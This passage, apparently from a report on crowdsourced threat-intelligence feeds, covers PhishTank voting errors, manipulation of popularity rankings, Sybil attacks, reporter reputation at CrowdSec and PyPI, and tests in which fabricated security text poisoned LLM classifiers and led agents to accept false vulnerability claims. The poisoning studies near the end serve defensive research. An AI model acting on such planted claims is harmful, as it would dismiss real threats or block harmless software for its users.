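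Moore and Clayton, in *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites*, examined 200,908 addresses that users submitted between February and September 2007. The 3,798 participants cast 881,511 votes, an average of 232 each, but 25 moderators cast 74% of them and most people voted only a few times. Two anti-phishing organisations supplied more than 60% of the reports.

The votes followed a power law, a distribution in which a few people do vastly more than everyone else. Among users with at least 30 votes, the share who had cast more than x votes was roughly

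(x / 30)^(−0.646)

About 23% of these users had therefore cast more than 300 votes, 5% more than 3,000 and 1% more than 30,000. If one person can vote on a large share of all reports, corrupting that person could do more damage than corrupting hundreds of occasional voters. That would weaken the usual argument for relying on a crowd, which is that many honest people will outvote a few dishonest ones.

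#### How often the votes were wrong

Voters judged 97% of the reports to be real phishing sites, and about 97% of decisions were unanimous. PhishTank replaced successfully disputed decisions without publicly recording the change, so Moore and Clayton had to keep rechecking its records to find mistakes. They found 42 reversals, in which voters had wrongly listed 39 sites and wrongly cleared three. The wrongly listed sites included eBay's main address and those of several banks. Twelve of the 42 original decisions had been unanimous.

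Moore and Clayton were not surprised that so few of the errors were wrongful clearances, since nearly all the reported sites really were phishing. But that gave voters far more chances to clear a phishing site than to list a harmless one. Perhaps voters had come to expect phishing and voted accordingly. Complaints probably also affected the count, because a bank will dispute being listed but a phisher won't dispute being cleared, and the phishing site may be offline before anyone else checks it. The three wrongful clearances are therefore best read as a minimum.

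Delay also let phishing sites through. In 24,254 cases, or 12% of the total, the site went offline before voting on PhishTank finished. The median wait for a decision was about 15 hours. A company whose own employees checked its list reached a decision an average of eight seconds after recording a site. Software that relied only on PhishTank's confirmed entries would have let users visit a site throughout the wait, even if every voter was honest.

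One of the three wrongly cleared addresses was on a domain where voters had correctly listed five others. PhishTank held a separate vote on each address, and criminals were generating many addresses for the same domains. Users cast over half a million votes on sites run by a single gang. Grouping the addresses would have made most of those votes unnecessary and given voters fewer chances to make a mistake.

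Voters rejected 44% of the reports from people who had submitted only one, compared with 1.2% of those from the most active submitters. Moore and Clayton couldn't see how each person had voted, but they could see who had taken part in split decisions. People with fewer than 100 votes took part in one 14% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the most active voters.

Moore and Clayton also identified 161 users who had cast most of their votes in split decisions. These users voted on the same reports nearly ninety times as often as chance would predict. Some could have been working together, or have been the same person, but Moore and Clayton thought it more likely that honest people were making the same mistakes. Part of the overlap also comes from how the group was chosen, because only about 3% of decisions were split and people who mostly voted on those would often vote on the same reports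 anyway. Finding a cluster of users who vote together is therefore not proof of fraud.

#### What Moore and Clayton concluded about manipulation

They concluded that PhishTank was particularly vulnerable to manipulation, although they did not observe any vote rigging or try it. They expected some attackers to protect their own phishing sites by voting that the reports were wrong, and others to try to discredit PhishTank by getting legitimate sites listed. Criminals had a motive, since someone had recently attacked several anti-phishing websites with floods of traffic.

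The obvious defences all had drawbacks. A cap on votes would restrict the most active volunteers, and an attacker could evade it by opening more accounts. Excluding everyone whose reports were wrong more than 5% of the time would remove 44% of submitters and lose 8,433 correct reports. PhishTank already gave more weight to users with a good record, but Moore and Clayton doubted that this would stop a determined attacker.

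Their main suggestion was to count only the moderators' votes during a suspected attack, which is practical because moderators already take part in nearly every decision. But someone has to suspect an attack first, and that is less likely when false votes clear sites than when they list them.

A later study, *Re-evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Web Security* (Chia and Knapskog, 2012), was more encouraging about crowds in general. It examined Web of Trust, which relied on users' ratings of websites. Participation was skewed there too, but the service identified bad domains more comprehensively than three automated services.

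### Popular sites on allowlists

Popularity rankings count visits, links or lookups, whereas votes record opinions about whether something is safe. Some security products still treat a high rank as evidence of safety. Quad9, a DNS service that blocks known malicious domains, exempted every domain in one such ranking, the Majestic Million, from blocking. This exemption prevents a false report from cutting users off from a major bank or shop.

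But popular domains are not always safe. *Tranco* (Le Pochat, Van Goethem and colleagues, 2018) reports that on 31 May 2018 the Majestic ranking contained 2,162 domains that Google Safe Browsing flagged as harmful. Three other rankings each contained between 224 and 1,011. Quad9's allowlist therefore included malicious domains whether or not anyone had manipulated the ranking.

Le Pochat and colleagues then tried to raise the rank of harmless domains they had registered, and succeeded with three of the four rankings. One faked page visit was enough to enter the top million sites of Alexa, at the time the best-known ranking, and a longer test reached 28,798th place. Getting into the Majestic ranking cost $500 by one method and nothing by another, though both took a lot of work. The fourth provider, Quantcast, counted the fake visitors but had not ranked the site. None of the providers removed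 the test domains after the researchers notified them. The researchers suspected that some site owners were already inflating their Alexa figures, but did not prove it.

#### How averaging raises the cost

They proposed Tranco as a remedy, a ranking that combined the four existing ones over 30 days. A site in place k on one list on one day scored 1/k, and Tranco ranked sites by their average score across lists and days. To reach a given place, an attacker therefore needed the same rank in all four lists, which took at least four times the effort of manipulating one.

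Someone who manipulated only one list could make up for it with a higher rank or more days on that list. On 31 October 2018, a domain could have entered Tranco's top million by spending one day in 11,091st place on a single list, or 30 days in 332,778th place. The two are equivalent because 1/11,091 is about equal to 30/332,778. To enter the top 100,000, the domain would have needed one day in 982nd place or 30 days in 29,479th place.

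This makes manipulation harder but still possible. In one test, Le Pochat and colleagues kept a domain in Alexa's top 100,000 for 48 of 52 days. By their figures, that would have been enough to enter Tranco's top million without manipulating the other lists. Tranco also has optional filters that remove domains found on only one list, or those that Safe Browsing flags as harmful. Anyone who uses a ranking as an allowlist has good reason to turn on both.

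#### Malicious domains at number one

KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that in the autumn of 2025, malicious domains repeatedly overtook Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft at the top of a ranking by the internet company Cloudflare. The domains belonged to Aisuru, a network of hundreds of thousands of hacked routers, cameras and similar devices. Cloudflare based the ranking on how often devices looked up each domain through its service, and the hacked devices were making enormous numbers of lookups.

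It isn't clear that anyone intended to manipulate the ranking. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said the attacker was "maybe" trying to influence it but was also attacking the lookup service. Alex Greenland, head of the anti-phishing company Epi, warned that browsers and other security systems use Cloudflare's ranking to judge whether domains are trustworthy. KrebsOnSecurity did not identify a product that had cleared an Aisuru domain because of its rank.

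Cloudflare first hid part of the domains' names and then removed the domains from the ranking on its website. At the time of the report, however, an Aisuru domain was still first in the downloadable version, so a program that downloaded the list would still have received the malicious domain.

Le Pochat and colleagues now include Cloudflare's ranking among the five lists they combine in Tranco, which still uses the 1/k rule over 30 days. Under that rule, a single day in first place on one list scores the same as 30 days in 150th place on all five. Averaging therefore protects least against someone who can reach the very top of one list, even briefly.

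#### Download counts for agent skills

Researchers have also shown that they could manipulate ClawHub's popularity figures. One of them, O'Reilly, told The Stack that he had inflated the download count of his own skill to more than 4,000, and that users take a high count as a sign of safety. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes a flaw that would have let an attacker make any skill number one on the site. Silverfort warned that many people and OpenClaw agents could then have installed a malicious skill. Neither demonstration is evidence that criminals did this.

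### Approvals and withdrawals in MoltThreats

MoltThreats has no equivalent of a "not spam" button. PromptIntel documents no function that lets an agent vote to clear an item, so the maintainers make that decision.

PromptIntel also runs a leaderboard that sorts agents by reputation and approval rate, which is presumably the share of an agent's reports that the maintainers accepted. The approval rate doesn't show how many of the rejected reports were true, and it falls when the maintainers wrongly reject a true report.

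The nova-hunting specification requires agents to ignore entries that have expired or that the maintainers have withdrawn. Expiry limits the damage from a false entry that nobody disputes, but it also ends protection against a real threat unless the maintainers renew the entry.

Users are less likely to notice a removal than an addition. The documentation requires an agent to tell its user about new protections, but not about the ones it removes. PromptIntel's five steps for turning a report into an entry don't cover who can request a withdrawal or what evidence the maintainers need. PromptIntel does mark withdrawn entries in the feed, so a subscriber who kept old copies could count them. Moore and Clayton had to keep rechecking PhishTank's published decisions to find the ones it had reversed.

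## Reporter reputation, consensus and human review

PromptIntel's maintainers can review every report by hand as long as only a few agents use MoltThreats. Larger feeds receive too many reports for that. CrowdSec, a security company whose users pool reports of hostile IP addresses, receives more than 60 million a day. Software has to decide which to accept, and people can review only a small share.

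The simplest automatic rule is to publish an entry once enough reporters agree. This fails wherever one party can open as many accounts as it likes, as on Moltbook. Operators have therefore tried to give more weight to reporters with a good record.

### Why counting accounts fails

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur distinguished an entity, meaning a real party, from an identity, the name under which it appears to others. A computer on a large network can observe only identities. If it stores copies of a file with five identities, one party may be behind all five, and the extra copies then give no protection.

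Douceur asked how a participant could tell the difference without a trusted authority that registers everyone. The participant could test newcomers with work that takes up most of an ordinary computer's capacity. For example, it might pick a random number y and ask for two values, x and z, such that a hash of all three ends in n binary zeros. A newcomer has to try values one after another, and each extra zero doubles the average time. The participant can check the answer with a single hash.

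Such a test limits fake identities but doesn't prevent them. A party with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can solve 50 puzzles in the time allowed and pass as 50 participants. Harder puzzles don't help, because they shut out the weakest honest participants first. The limit holds only if the tester challenges everyone at the same moment. Otherwise one computer can register any number of identities by solving puzzles one after another.

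The other possibility is vouching, in which a network accepts any newcomer whom q existing members support. Once q members are dishonest, they can admit any number of invented newcomers. Even one dishonest party with an ordinary computer can gain several identities if the honest members run their tests at different times. With C honest members, it can gain C/q identities, rounded down, or 200 in a network of 1,000 honest members that requires five vouchers.

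Douceur concluded that only a central authority could prevent Sybil attacks in practice. Without one, prevention would require everyone to have nearly equal resources, the whole network to be tested simultaneously, and each newcomer to be vouched for by more participants than there are dishonest parties. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, which covered 90 papers, found no general solution. The most common proposal was still to test newcomers' resources.

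A threat feed's operator can act as the central authority that the networks in Douceur's model lack, but it still needs a way to tell people apart. Douceur warned that systems often rely on someone else for this without noticing. One file-storage system identified its members partly by their IP addresses, so it relied on the organisations that assign them, and a proposed privacy feature for newer IP addresses would have undermined it. A feed that treats each email address as a separate person relies on email providers in the same way. PyPI, the main public library of Python software, now rejects disposable addresses at registration, according to its safety and security engineer, Mike Fiedler. This makes extra accounts harder to open, though many people have several ordinary addresses.

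### From many reports to one entry

Since operators can't rule out fake accounts, they try to make them useless. A typical procedure has five steps:

1. Weight each report by the reporter's past accuracy.
2. Require reports from unrelated networks.
3. Compare the reports with sensors that the operator trusts.
4. Exclude items known to be harmless.
5. Send the cases that remain doubtful to a person.

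Suppose a feed accepts an entry when its reporters' weights add up to at least 5. A new account has a weight of 0.01, and a reporter with a long, accurate record has 0.9. If someone opens 200 accounts to report a bakery's website, their combined weight is 200 × 0.01 = 2, so the feed rejects the entry. When six proven reporters report a fake bank page, their combined weight is 6 × 0.9 = 5.4, and the feed accepts it. If every report counted equally, the bakery would have 200 votes against it and the fake bank would have six.

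| Who reports | Total weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 200 new accounts | 2.0 | Fails |
| 500 new accounts | 5.0 | Passes |
| 5 proven reporters | 4.5 | Fails |
| 5 proven reporters and 50 new accounts | 5.0 | Passes |
| 6 proven reporters | 5.4 | Passes |

A low weight therefore only raises the number of accounts an attacker needs, and 500 accounts may still be cheap to obtain. Capping the combined weight of all new accounts works better. If the cap is 1, new accounts can't pass an entry alone, however many there are. Four proven reporters and the full cap add up to only 4.6, so at least five proven reporters have to agree.

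The second step deals with proven reporters who are not independent. Six servers at one hosting company may belong to one customer or sit behind the same faulty firewall. Their votes are then worth less than six independent votes, as with copied antivirus verdicts. Requiring votes from several networks helps against both problems, but not against forged packets like those in the Tor attack.

Low starting odds are another reason to exclude known-good items. Suppose each reporter is right nine times out of ten, about harmless and malicious items alike. Each independent report of malice then multiplies the odds that the item is malicious by 9. If the starting odds are even, two reports raise them to 81 to 1. But if only about one in a thousand such items is malicious, two reports raise the odds to just 81 to 1,000, so the item is still probably harmless. It takes five reports to reach 59 to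 1. For a server that much of the internet depends on, the starting odds are so low, and a wrong listing would do so much harm, that an operator may reasonably refuse to list it automatically on any number of reports.

### CrowdSec's two scores

CrowdSec has published an unusually detailed description of such a system. Its free software, the Security Engine, searches a server's logs for attack patterns, such as repeated failed logins. Users can share the address that triggered the pattern and receive a blocklist built from everyone's reports in return. As of November 2026, CrowdSec counts more than 300,000 active engines in 190 countries.

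CrowdSec gives one trust score to the pattern and another to the user. The pattern's score depends partly on how easily an attacker could have forged the address, which is the weakness that the Tor attack exploited. It also depends on how reliably the pattern indicates malice, since a badly configured server can flag an ordinary visitor as an attacker. CrowdSec rates this confidence from 0 to 3. It keeps all the reports from a pattern at level 3, half at level 2, a quarter at level 1 and none at level 0. It also ignores reports from any pattern that a user has edited, even slightly, because it cannot vet how the edited version behaves.

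The user's score depends first on their engine reporting regularly over a long period, which takes computing power and bandwidth. This is a resource test of the kind Douceur analysed, except that it never ends, so an attacker can't pass it with one account and then move the same resources to the next. CrowdSec acknowledges that a long record doesn't prove good intentions and values it mainly because it makes poisoning take more resources.

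The score also reflects how well a user's reports agree with those from CrowdSec's honeypots, decoy servers that no legitimate visitor has a reason to attack. CrowdSec runs them in several public clouds and on partners' networks, and treats their reports as true because it uses only patterns that are hard to forge. The order of reports matters because a user who reports an address before a honeypot reports it for the same behaviour probably runs a real server that saw the attack. A later report could be a copy. CrowdSec also lowers a user's score if other users have reported that user's address as hostile.

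Honeypots can check only some kinds of report, though. According to CrowdSec, they detect blind scanning of the whole internet but miss attacks aimed at a particular business. A user can therefore earn a good score by reporting common attacks that honeypots confirm, and then report a targeted attack that no honeypot can confirm or refute. The operator has to assume that users who report common attacks accurately will also report targeted ones accurately.

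An address reaches CrowdSec's shared list only after engines with at least six months of accurate reports agree on it. CrowdSec requires 50 engines for some patterns and many more for others, and they must be spread over many networks. More than 22 million addresses passed this stage in the three months before CrowdSec described the process. Rules then remove background noise and known-safe addresses, such as DNS servers and the shared machines that deliver content for many websites. The final list holds between 50,000 and 350,000 addresses, depending on the subscriber's setup, or roughly 0.2% to 1.6% of those that passed. Most of the removed addresses are probably not errors, because CrowdSec also removes real attackers that are irrelevant to most subscribers.

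People mainly review the rules. At a recurring meeting called Human In the Loop, staff look at addresses the rules accepted or rejected, and change the rules if they disagree. They can run a new rule in "shadow mode", where its verdicts have no effect, and they can replay past data with different rules after a suspected poisoning. Checking the rejected addresses is useful because complaints from subscribers would mostly reveal wrongful blocks.

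CrowdSec says its blocklists have "zero false positives" but offers no measurement to support this. It holds regular meetings to find mistakes, so it presumably finds some. It also says that 36% of the addresses on its high-threat list appear in no other source, and that it flags addresses one to ten weeks before other vendors. These results are impressive only if the entries are correct, because an address that no other source lists could be an early discovery or an error, and the percentage alone isn't enough to tell which.

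### Who grades the reporters

A system that scores reporters by accuracy needs a way to check which reports were right. CrowdSec partly uses honeypots for this. Cloudmark, an email-security company, built a similar system for spam. *Reputation Based Approach for Efficient Filtration of Spam* describes how Cloudmark collects reports from millions of honeypots, customers and other sensors. Its Trust Evaluation System gives each suspect message a reputation based on the reputations of the people and sensors that reported it. The system then updates each reporter's reputation based on how well that reporter has identified unwanted mail in the past.

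The two calculations depend on each other, because trusted reporters determine which messages count as spam, and reporting those messages makes them more trusted. This works well if outside evidence regularly corrects the result. If the only test were agreement with other trusted reporters, a shared mistake would reinforce itself. Suppose many trusted users mark a shop's newsletter as spam because they have forgotten subscribing to it. The system would accept their verdict, raise their scores, and lower the scores of the users who correctly objected. Cloudmark's honeypots reduce this danger for spam sent to random addresses, but these decoy addresses never receive the newsletter because they aren't subscribed to it, so they provide no evidence about it.

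Outsiders have had difficulty judging how well these systems work. *Trusting Spam Reporters*, an academic paper on the same approach, criticised earlier proposals for disclosing few details of how they worked. It set out to measure how much spam a filter could catch using reports from trustworthy users, with the aim of recognising spam campaigns earlier so that fewer messages were delivered. Reputation can improve speed as well as accuracy, since a feed can act on fewer reports when they come from trusted users.

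### Trust among intrusion detectors

Researchers have studied the same questions for collaborative intrusion detection, in which programs that watch different networks for attacks exchange alerts and requests for advice. Early designs relied on participants being honest. Later ones gave each participant a trust value and updated it based on experience.

A reporter's starting reputation matters a great deal. *Intrusion-aware Alert Validation Algorithm for Cooperative Distributed Intrusion Detection Schemes* (2009) proposes a scheme for wireless sensors in which every node starts at 50, which stands for uncertainty. Successful interactions raise the score towards a threshold for trustworthy nodes, and unsuccessful ones lower it towards a threshold for untrustworthy nodes. A neutral start makes sense if one organisation installed all the sensors, but it would be dangerous for a feed open to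 the public. In the earlier example, 200 new accounts at half weight would contribute 100, twenty times the threshold.

*A Distributed Sequential Algorithm for Collaborative Intrusion Detection Networks* (2010) criticizes most schemes for combining answers by a simple or weighted average and ignoring the cost of a wrong decision. It instead uses sequential hypothesis testing, in which a detector collects opinions until the evidence is strong enough in either direction.

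A detector that consults the reporters who are right nine times out of ten might start from even odds and stop when the odds reach 50 to 1 for malice or for harmlessness. Two agreeing opinions are enough, because they give odds of 81 to 1. If the first two disagree, they cancel out and the detector needs at least two more, so contested cases get more opinions than easy ones. An operator who considers wrongful blocking especially harmful can require 500 to 1 before blocking, which takes three agreeing opinions, and accept lower odds before clearing. These figures assume that the opinions are independent.

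Dishonest participants make the accuracy figures unreliable. *On Blockchain Architectures for Trust-Based Collaborative Intrusion Detection* (2021) lists three main attacks by insiders: Sybil attacks, collusion, and betrayal, in which a trusted member turns against the others. It proposes keeping alerts and trust scores in a blockchain, a shared record that members extend by agreement, which would make it hard for anyone to quietly rewrite a bad history later. The blockchain would still accept a false alert from a trusted member, and that alert would be as hard to alter as a true one.

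### What a good record can't guarantee

Betrayal by a trusted reporter is hard to prevent because reputation describes past behaviour. *Augmenting Zero Trust Architecture to Endpoints Using Blockchain* (2021), a review of security designs, notes that a participant could slowly build a high reputation and then broadcast forged alerts. The usual countermeasure is to raise reputation slowly and cut it quickly after false reports. CrowdSec says that a contributor needs months of accurate reports to reach the highest rank, and that wrong information causes "a severe and immediate loss". This limits how often a reporter can cheat, but it does not prevent the first false report, and the penalty applies only after somebody notices.

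According to the same CrowdSec explanation, contributors at the highest rank can publish without the validation others need. This is hard to reconcile with a minimum of 50 engines, and it may describe an earlier version of the system. The difference is important because a single trusted contributor can create an entry under the exemption but not under the 50-engine minimum.

An honest reporter's clean record can be good evidence of a low error rate, but it can't show that the rate is zero. If a reporter makes errors at a rate e, the chance of n correct reports in a row is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 3%, the chance of 100 correct reports is 0.97^100, or about 5%, so a clean record of 100 reports is good evidence that the error rate is below about 3%. Applying that figure to the next report assumes that it will come from the same person, working in the same way, as the last hundred.

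That assumption fails when an account is stolen. In July 2025, emails led PyPI users to a copy of the site at a nearly identical address. According to Talk Python's *Security of everything at PyCon 2026*, a podcast interview with Fiedler and two colleagues, the fake site relayed everything to the real one, including the six-digit codes that many people use as a second proof of identity. Four of PyPI's more than one million users logged in through it. The attackers used one of those accounts to publish two malicious versions of num2words, a small package that a very popular AI library depends on.

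The stolen accounts belonged to software authors, and nobody used them to file false threat reports. But the project's good history made the malicious versions more dangerous, because other people's software installed them automatically. A trusted reporter's account would attract attackers for the same reason. Users with hardware keys or passkeys were safe from this attack, since those work only at the real site's address. PyPI now asks people who log in with six-digit codes to prove their identity again if their IP address changes. Operators of a feed that lets a few reporters trigger blocks have good reason to require hardware keys or passkeys from those reporters, even if that would be too much trouble for everyone else.

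### PyPI's quarantine

PyPI has gone furthest in letting trusted reporters act before a person checks their reports. People create 700 to 800 new projects on the site every day, and in 2024 it had one full-time security employee. Any logged-in user can press a button to report a project as malware. PyPI requires the login so that it can track reports and prevent abuse (*Malware Reporting Evolved*, 2024). Selected security researchers, whom PyPI calls Observers, can also submit reports directly from their own software.

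Until August 2024, the main way PyPI administrators could respond to a malware report was to delete the project. They could rarely undo a deletion, so acting on a doubtful report risked destroying legitimate work, while waiting left possible malware available. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes an intermediate state. A quarantined project keeps its files, but its owner can't change it, and it disappears from the index that installation tools read, so nobody can install it in the normal way. An administrator can later delete the project or clear it and make it available again. Fiedler designed the controls to work on a phone because administrators often have to act at night or on holiday.

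PyPI administrators quarantined about 140 projects in the first months and released only one. That project contained deliberately obscured code, which PyPI's rules forbid, and its owner corrected it after administrators got in touch. The single release suggests careful selection, but it doesn't give a false positive rate, because administrators had chosen the cases by hand and nobody independent re-examined the projects they deleted.

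PyPI then proposed to quarantine projects automatically after reports from two Observers, or from one Observer and one ordinary user. The rule would count at most one report from ordinary users, so a thousand Sybil accounts could not trigger a quarantine on their own. This is the simplest form of the cap in the earlier example. The rule gives Observers a lot of power, since one mistaken Observer and one mistaken user could take a legitimate project offline. PyPI considered this acceptable because an administrator could reverse a quarantine without losing anything.

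By 2026 PyPI was using a version of automatic quarantine. Fiedler told Talk Python that some volunteers have "almost zero" false positives, and that their reports can put a package into quarantine until a person clears or deletes it. Fiedler said that tools run by one volunteer, Kamil Mankowski in Austria, often report malware within 30 minutes of publication, with no false positives. These are the operator's own descriptions. PyPI promised in April to explain the system but had not done so on its blog by late November, so outsiders don't know how much weight it gives each reporter. In June, *Alpha-Omega × Python Software Foundation (PyCon US 2026 Sponsor Presentation)* (Larson, 2026) still listed automatic quarantine by trusted reporters as planned work.

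Two attacks tested it in the spring of 2026. Attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models, and telnyx, a package for a communications service. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the times.

| | LiteLLM | telnyx |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to first report | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 45 min |
| First report to quarantine | 1 h 12 min | 1 h 57 min |
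| Total exposure | 2 h 32 min | 3 h 42 min |
| What led to quarantine | 13 user reports, then review | Trusted reports, automatically |

The automatic quarantine was the slower of the two. Two cases are too few to show that automation is slower in general, and LiteLLM's popularity probably attracted more reports and quicker attention. But automation has to wait until enough trusted reporters have filed reports, while a person can act on one convincing report. Automation's advantage is that it also works when no administrator is awake.

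Users kept downloading the malicious LiteLLM versions while the first report awaited confirmation. They downloaded them more than 119,000 times in 152 minutes. If the rate was steady, about 56,000 of those downloads took place in the 72 minutes between the first report and the quarantine. A rule to quarantine packages on the first report would have prevented those downloads, but it would also have let any single user take down one of the most widely used packages in AI development.

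The LiteLLM reports came from concerned users and, according to PyPI, sped up its response. Giving newcomers almost no weight in automatic decisions is sensible, but ignoring them altogether would waste true warnings. A feed can use two thresholds, a low one for requesting human review and a high one for blocking automatically. In the earlier example, 200 new accounts with a total weight of 2 could not get the bakery listed, but they could send it to a reviewer, who would see that it is harmless. Reviewers have limited time, though, and a flood of false reports could use it up. PyPI handled over 2,000 malware reports in 2025 and says it dealt with 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day, while a few took up to four days (PyPI, 2025).

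Quarantine could also disrupt established software. As PyPI built it in 2024, it applied to a whole project, so one bad version would make all the earlier, harmless versions unavailable too. PyPI accepted this because most malware came in new projects with a single version. Attacks on mature projects, such as those on LiteLLM and telnyx, were rare. The disruption is reasonable when a report is true, but a false report would leave everyone who depends on the project unable to install any version until an administrator stepped in.

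### The COVID-19 volunteers

Most of the evidence so far comes from the operators. An independent study, *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022), followed the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer community that formed early in the pandemic, when criminals were setting up fake sites about masks, tests and relief payments. With more than 4,000 members, it was the largest known community of its kind at the time. The study examined whether so many people working together would find threats that existing services missed.

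Members could submit suspicious domains for a free public blocklist. The coalition checked submissions automatically using VirusTotal, and many of the members' domains never reached the list because they didn't meet its high threshold. The list consisted mostly of information that the security industry already had.

Bouwman and colleagues found that the vetting kept the false positive rate low, as intended. But only 1.4% to 3.6% of the listed domains were related to COVID-19, the subject the volunteers had come together to work on. The rest were generic threats, such as ordinary phishing, for which other defences already existed.

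The few entries related to COVID-19 were the most valuable part of the list. Existing abuse-detection services had already identified 58.4% of all the domains when the coalition listed them, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. The volunteers were finding new domains, but their quality check favoured ones that others had already found.

A domain that criminals have just registered has few detections on VirusTotal, as does a harmless domain that someone has falsely reported, so a high threshold rejects both. Someone has to examine the site to tell them apart, and the coalition had 4,000 members who might have done so.

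## Feed entries that language models read or classify

A language model can read every report and its supporting evidence, so feed operators no longer have to choose between counting detections and recruiting thousands of volunteers. During curation, the model can sort raw reports or inspect the reported item, as Gemini does for ClawHub. During enforcement, it can read a published entry and decide whether an action matches it, as an agent does with SHIELD.md.

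A conventional firewall compares an address with a list and ignores any comment beside it, but a language model reads the comment too. Someone who writes a persuasive description of a threat may therefore get the model to accept a false entry or dismiss a true one.

### Fabricated text and the sorting of reports

Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025), in *False Alarms, Real Damage*, tested the classifiers in systems that collect public posts and pick out those about computer security for analysts to read. They used ChatGPT to write 11,074 texts that had the style and vocabulary of security alerts but were about something else. Three security professionals removed 1,340 that looked unconvincing. A classifier failed each time it labelled one of the remaining texts as security-related.

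The texts imitated tweets from 2016 to 2018 and, in a second test, extracts from threat reports published between 2020 and 2024. The table, from the January 2026 revision, gives the share of fabricated texts that each classifier accepted.

| Classifier | Tweets | Report extracts | Longer extracts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised classifier | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 81% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 68% | 74% | 69% |

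The specialised classifier is a small neural network trained on the same collection of tweets. The comparison is slightly biased against it, because the researchers kept adjusting the fabricated texts until they fooled this classifier. But it also did worst before the adjustments, when it accepted 87% of the fabricated texts and the two GPT models each accepted 51%.

Both GPT models are old, and GPT-5-mini was small even when it was new, so current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But better classification wouldn't stop false threat reports, because the classifiers only had to decide whether a text was about security, not whether the threat existed. Even a perfect classifier would pass on a false report that a harmless recipe skill steals passwords, because the report is about security. The 75% figure is better evidence that someone could fill a review queue with irrelevant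 material. It doesn't measure how many false threat reports would fool ChatGPT.

The fabricated texts did more damage when the specialised classifier learned from them. Shafee and colleagues retrained it in seven rounds, adding more mislabelled fabricated texts each time. Performance stayed high until they had added about 4,500. After 9,402, nearly half of the texts labelled as security-related were fabricated, and the classifier missed about half of the real ones, compared with 7% after the first round. The same three professionals stood in for the analysts who would have to approve training texts in a real system. They had known from the start that every text was fake, so the experiment doesn't show how many would get past a reviewer who was checking the facts.

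Reviewers could not rely on style to catch machine-written feed entries. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which people failed to recognise machine-written threat intelligence, whatever their background.

### False claims in public security knowledge

*Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) came closer to testing whether models can tell true claims from false ones. The researchers studied security agents that search a library of 8,651 public write-ups about software vulnerabilities and act on what they find. They planted write-ups that each contained a false claim, then checked whether the agent's plan depended on it. Agents that accepted the claim dismissed a real vulnerability or wasted effort on a plan that could not work.

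One set of tests used 11 real vulnerabilities and the model Claude Opus 4.6. Three were famous and thoroughly documented, including the 2021 flaw in the logging software Log4j, and the agent never accepted the false claims about them. The other eight became public after the model's training data ended, and the agent accepted the false claims about seven of them every time. An older Claude model had also accepted the claim about the eighth, which concerned the database Redis, but Opus 4.6 had enough information about the relevant part of Redis to reject it.

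In a separate set of security exercises, the planted write-up was the only one available on its subject. Claude accepted the false claim in all five exercises it was tested on, and GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each accepted it in all nine of theirs.

Park and colleagues concluded that whether an agent accepts a claim depends mainly on what evidence it has against that claim. They distinguish three levels, and the middle column below shows the kind of claim an agent feed might receive at each one.

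| What could disprove the claim | A similar claim in an agent feed | Result in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Code or files that the agent can read | This skill opens the user's password file | Almost always rejected |
| The model's general knowledge | This well-known library sends data to its maker | Depends on the model |
| Only information that the agent lacks | This server sends harmful replies to some visitors | Accepted by every model |

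In one exercise, all three models accepted a false claim when they had only the planted write-up, but an agent using its normal tools rejected the claim after finding code that contradicted it.

The levels fit the results almost perfectly, but for the real vulnerabilities, the researchers assigned the levels partly according to which claims the agent had accepted, so these cases can't independently test the theory. The 100% rates also come from an unfavourable situation that the researchers arranged. In some tests they gave the planted write-up directly to the agent, and in others they removed correct write-ups that would have competed with it. The rates therefore measure what an agent does after it reads a false claim and has no contrary information, not how often that happens outside the laboratory.

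An agent reading a threat feed often has no other source to check an entry against, because the feed's most useful entries concern threats that nobody else has written about yet. The agents also made little effort to check claims in other ways. When a claim depended on a program's exact version or behaviour, none of them tried to identify the version or test the behaviour.

### Authoritative sources and direct verification

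Park and colleagues tested two defences. The first was an instruction to separate claims the agent could verify from those it could not. In five exercises where the agent had always accepted the false claim, acceptance fell to zero or nearly zero. The agent marked the claims as unverified and went back to the source code. This is a large effect for a change in wording, but five exercises are few, and the agent had source code to check in all of them. Without such evidence, the instruction can make an agent more cautious but can't help it determine whether a claim is true.

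The second defence was to retrieve several write-ups and compare them. This substantially reduced acceptance when correct write-ups existed, but failed when there were none. The researchers give no percentage for the reduction. Like counting antivirus verdicts, this defence depends on independent sources.

Jia and colleagues tried to improve the comparison by scoring each source. Their method, AuthRank, adapts PageRank, which Google originally used to rank web pages. A language model compares pairs of documents, and if a later one continues the claims of an earlier one, AuthRank counts this as a citation. A document scores well if many others cite it, especially if those score well themselves. The score falls slowly as a document ages and rises if its author's previous work scored well. The model that answers the analyst's question receives the scores with instructions to prefer high-scoring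 documents.

In one demonstration, a hypothetical attacker published a blog post vouching for a domain they planned to use later. A language model without AuthRank relied on that post alone and called the domain benign, but with AuthRank it answered that it did not know. In five other cases, the researchers planted ten false passages about a known hacking group. The model answered correctly in four cases and declined to answer in one, where its search had returned only false passages. On a standard set of general questions with planted wrong answers, AuthRank's scores improved accuracy by about 10 to 15% in most cases.

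An honest first report by an unknown author also scores badly, because nothing cites it yet. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this but did not measure how often it would suppress a true warning. They also assumed that the attacker doesn't know about the scores. An "unknown" result protects a subscriber only if the agent then stops to ask, but under SHIELD.md, an agent that finds no matching threat proceeds.

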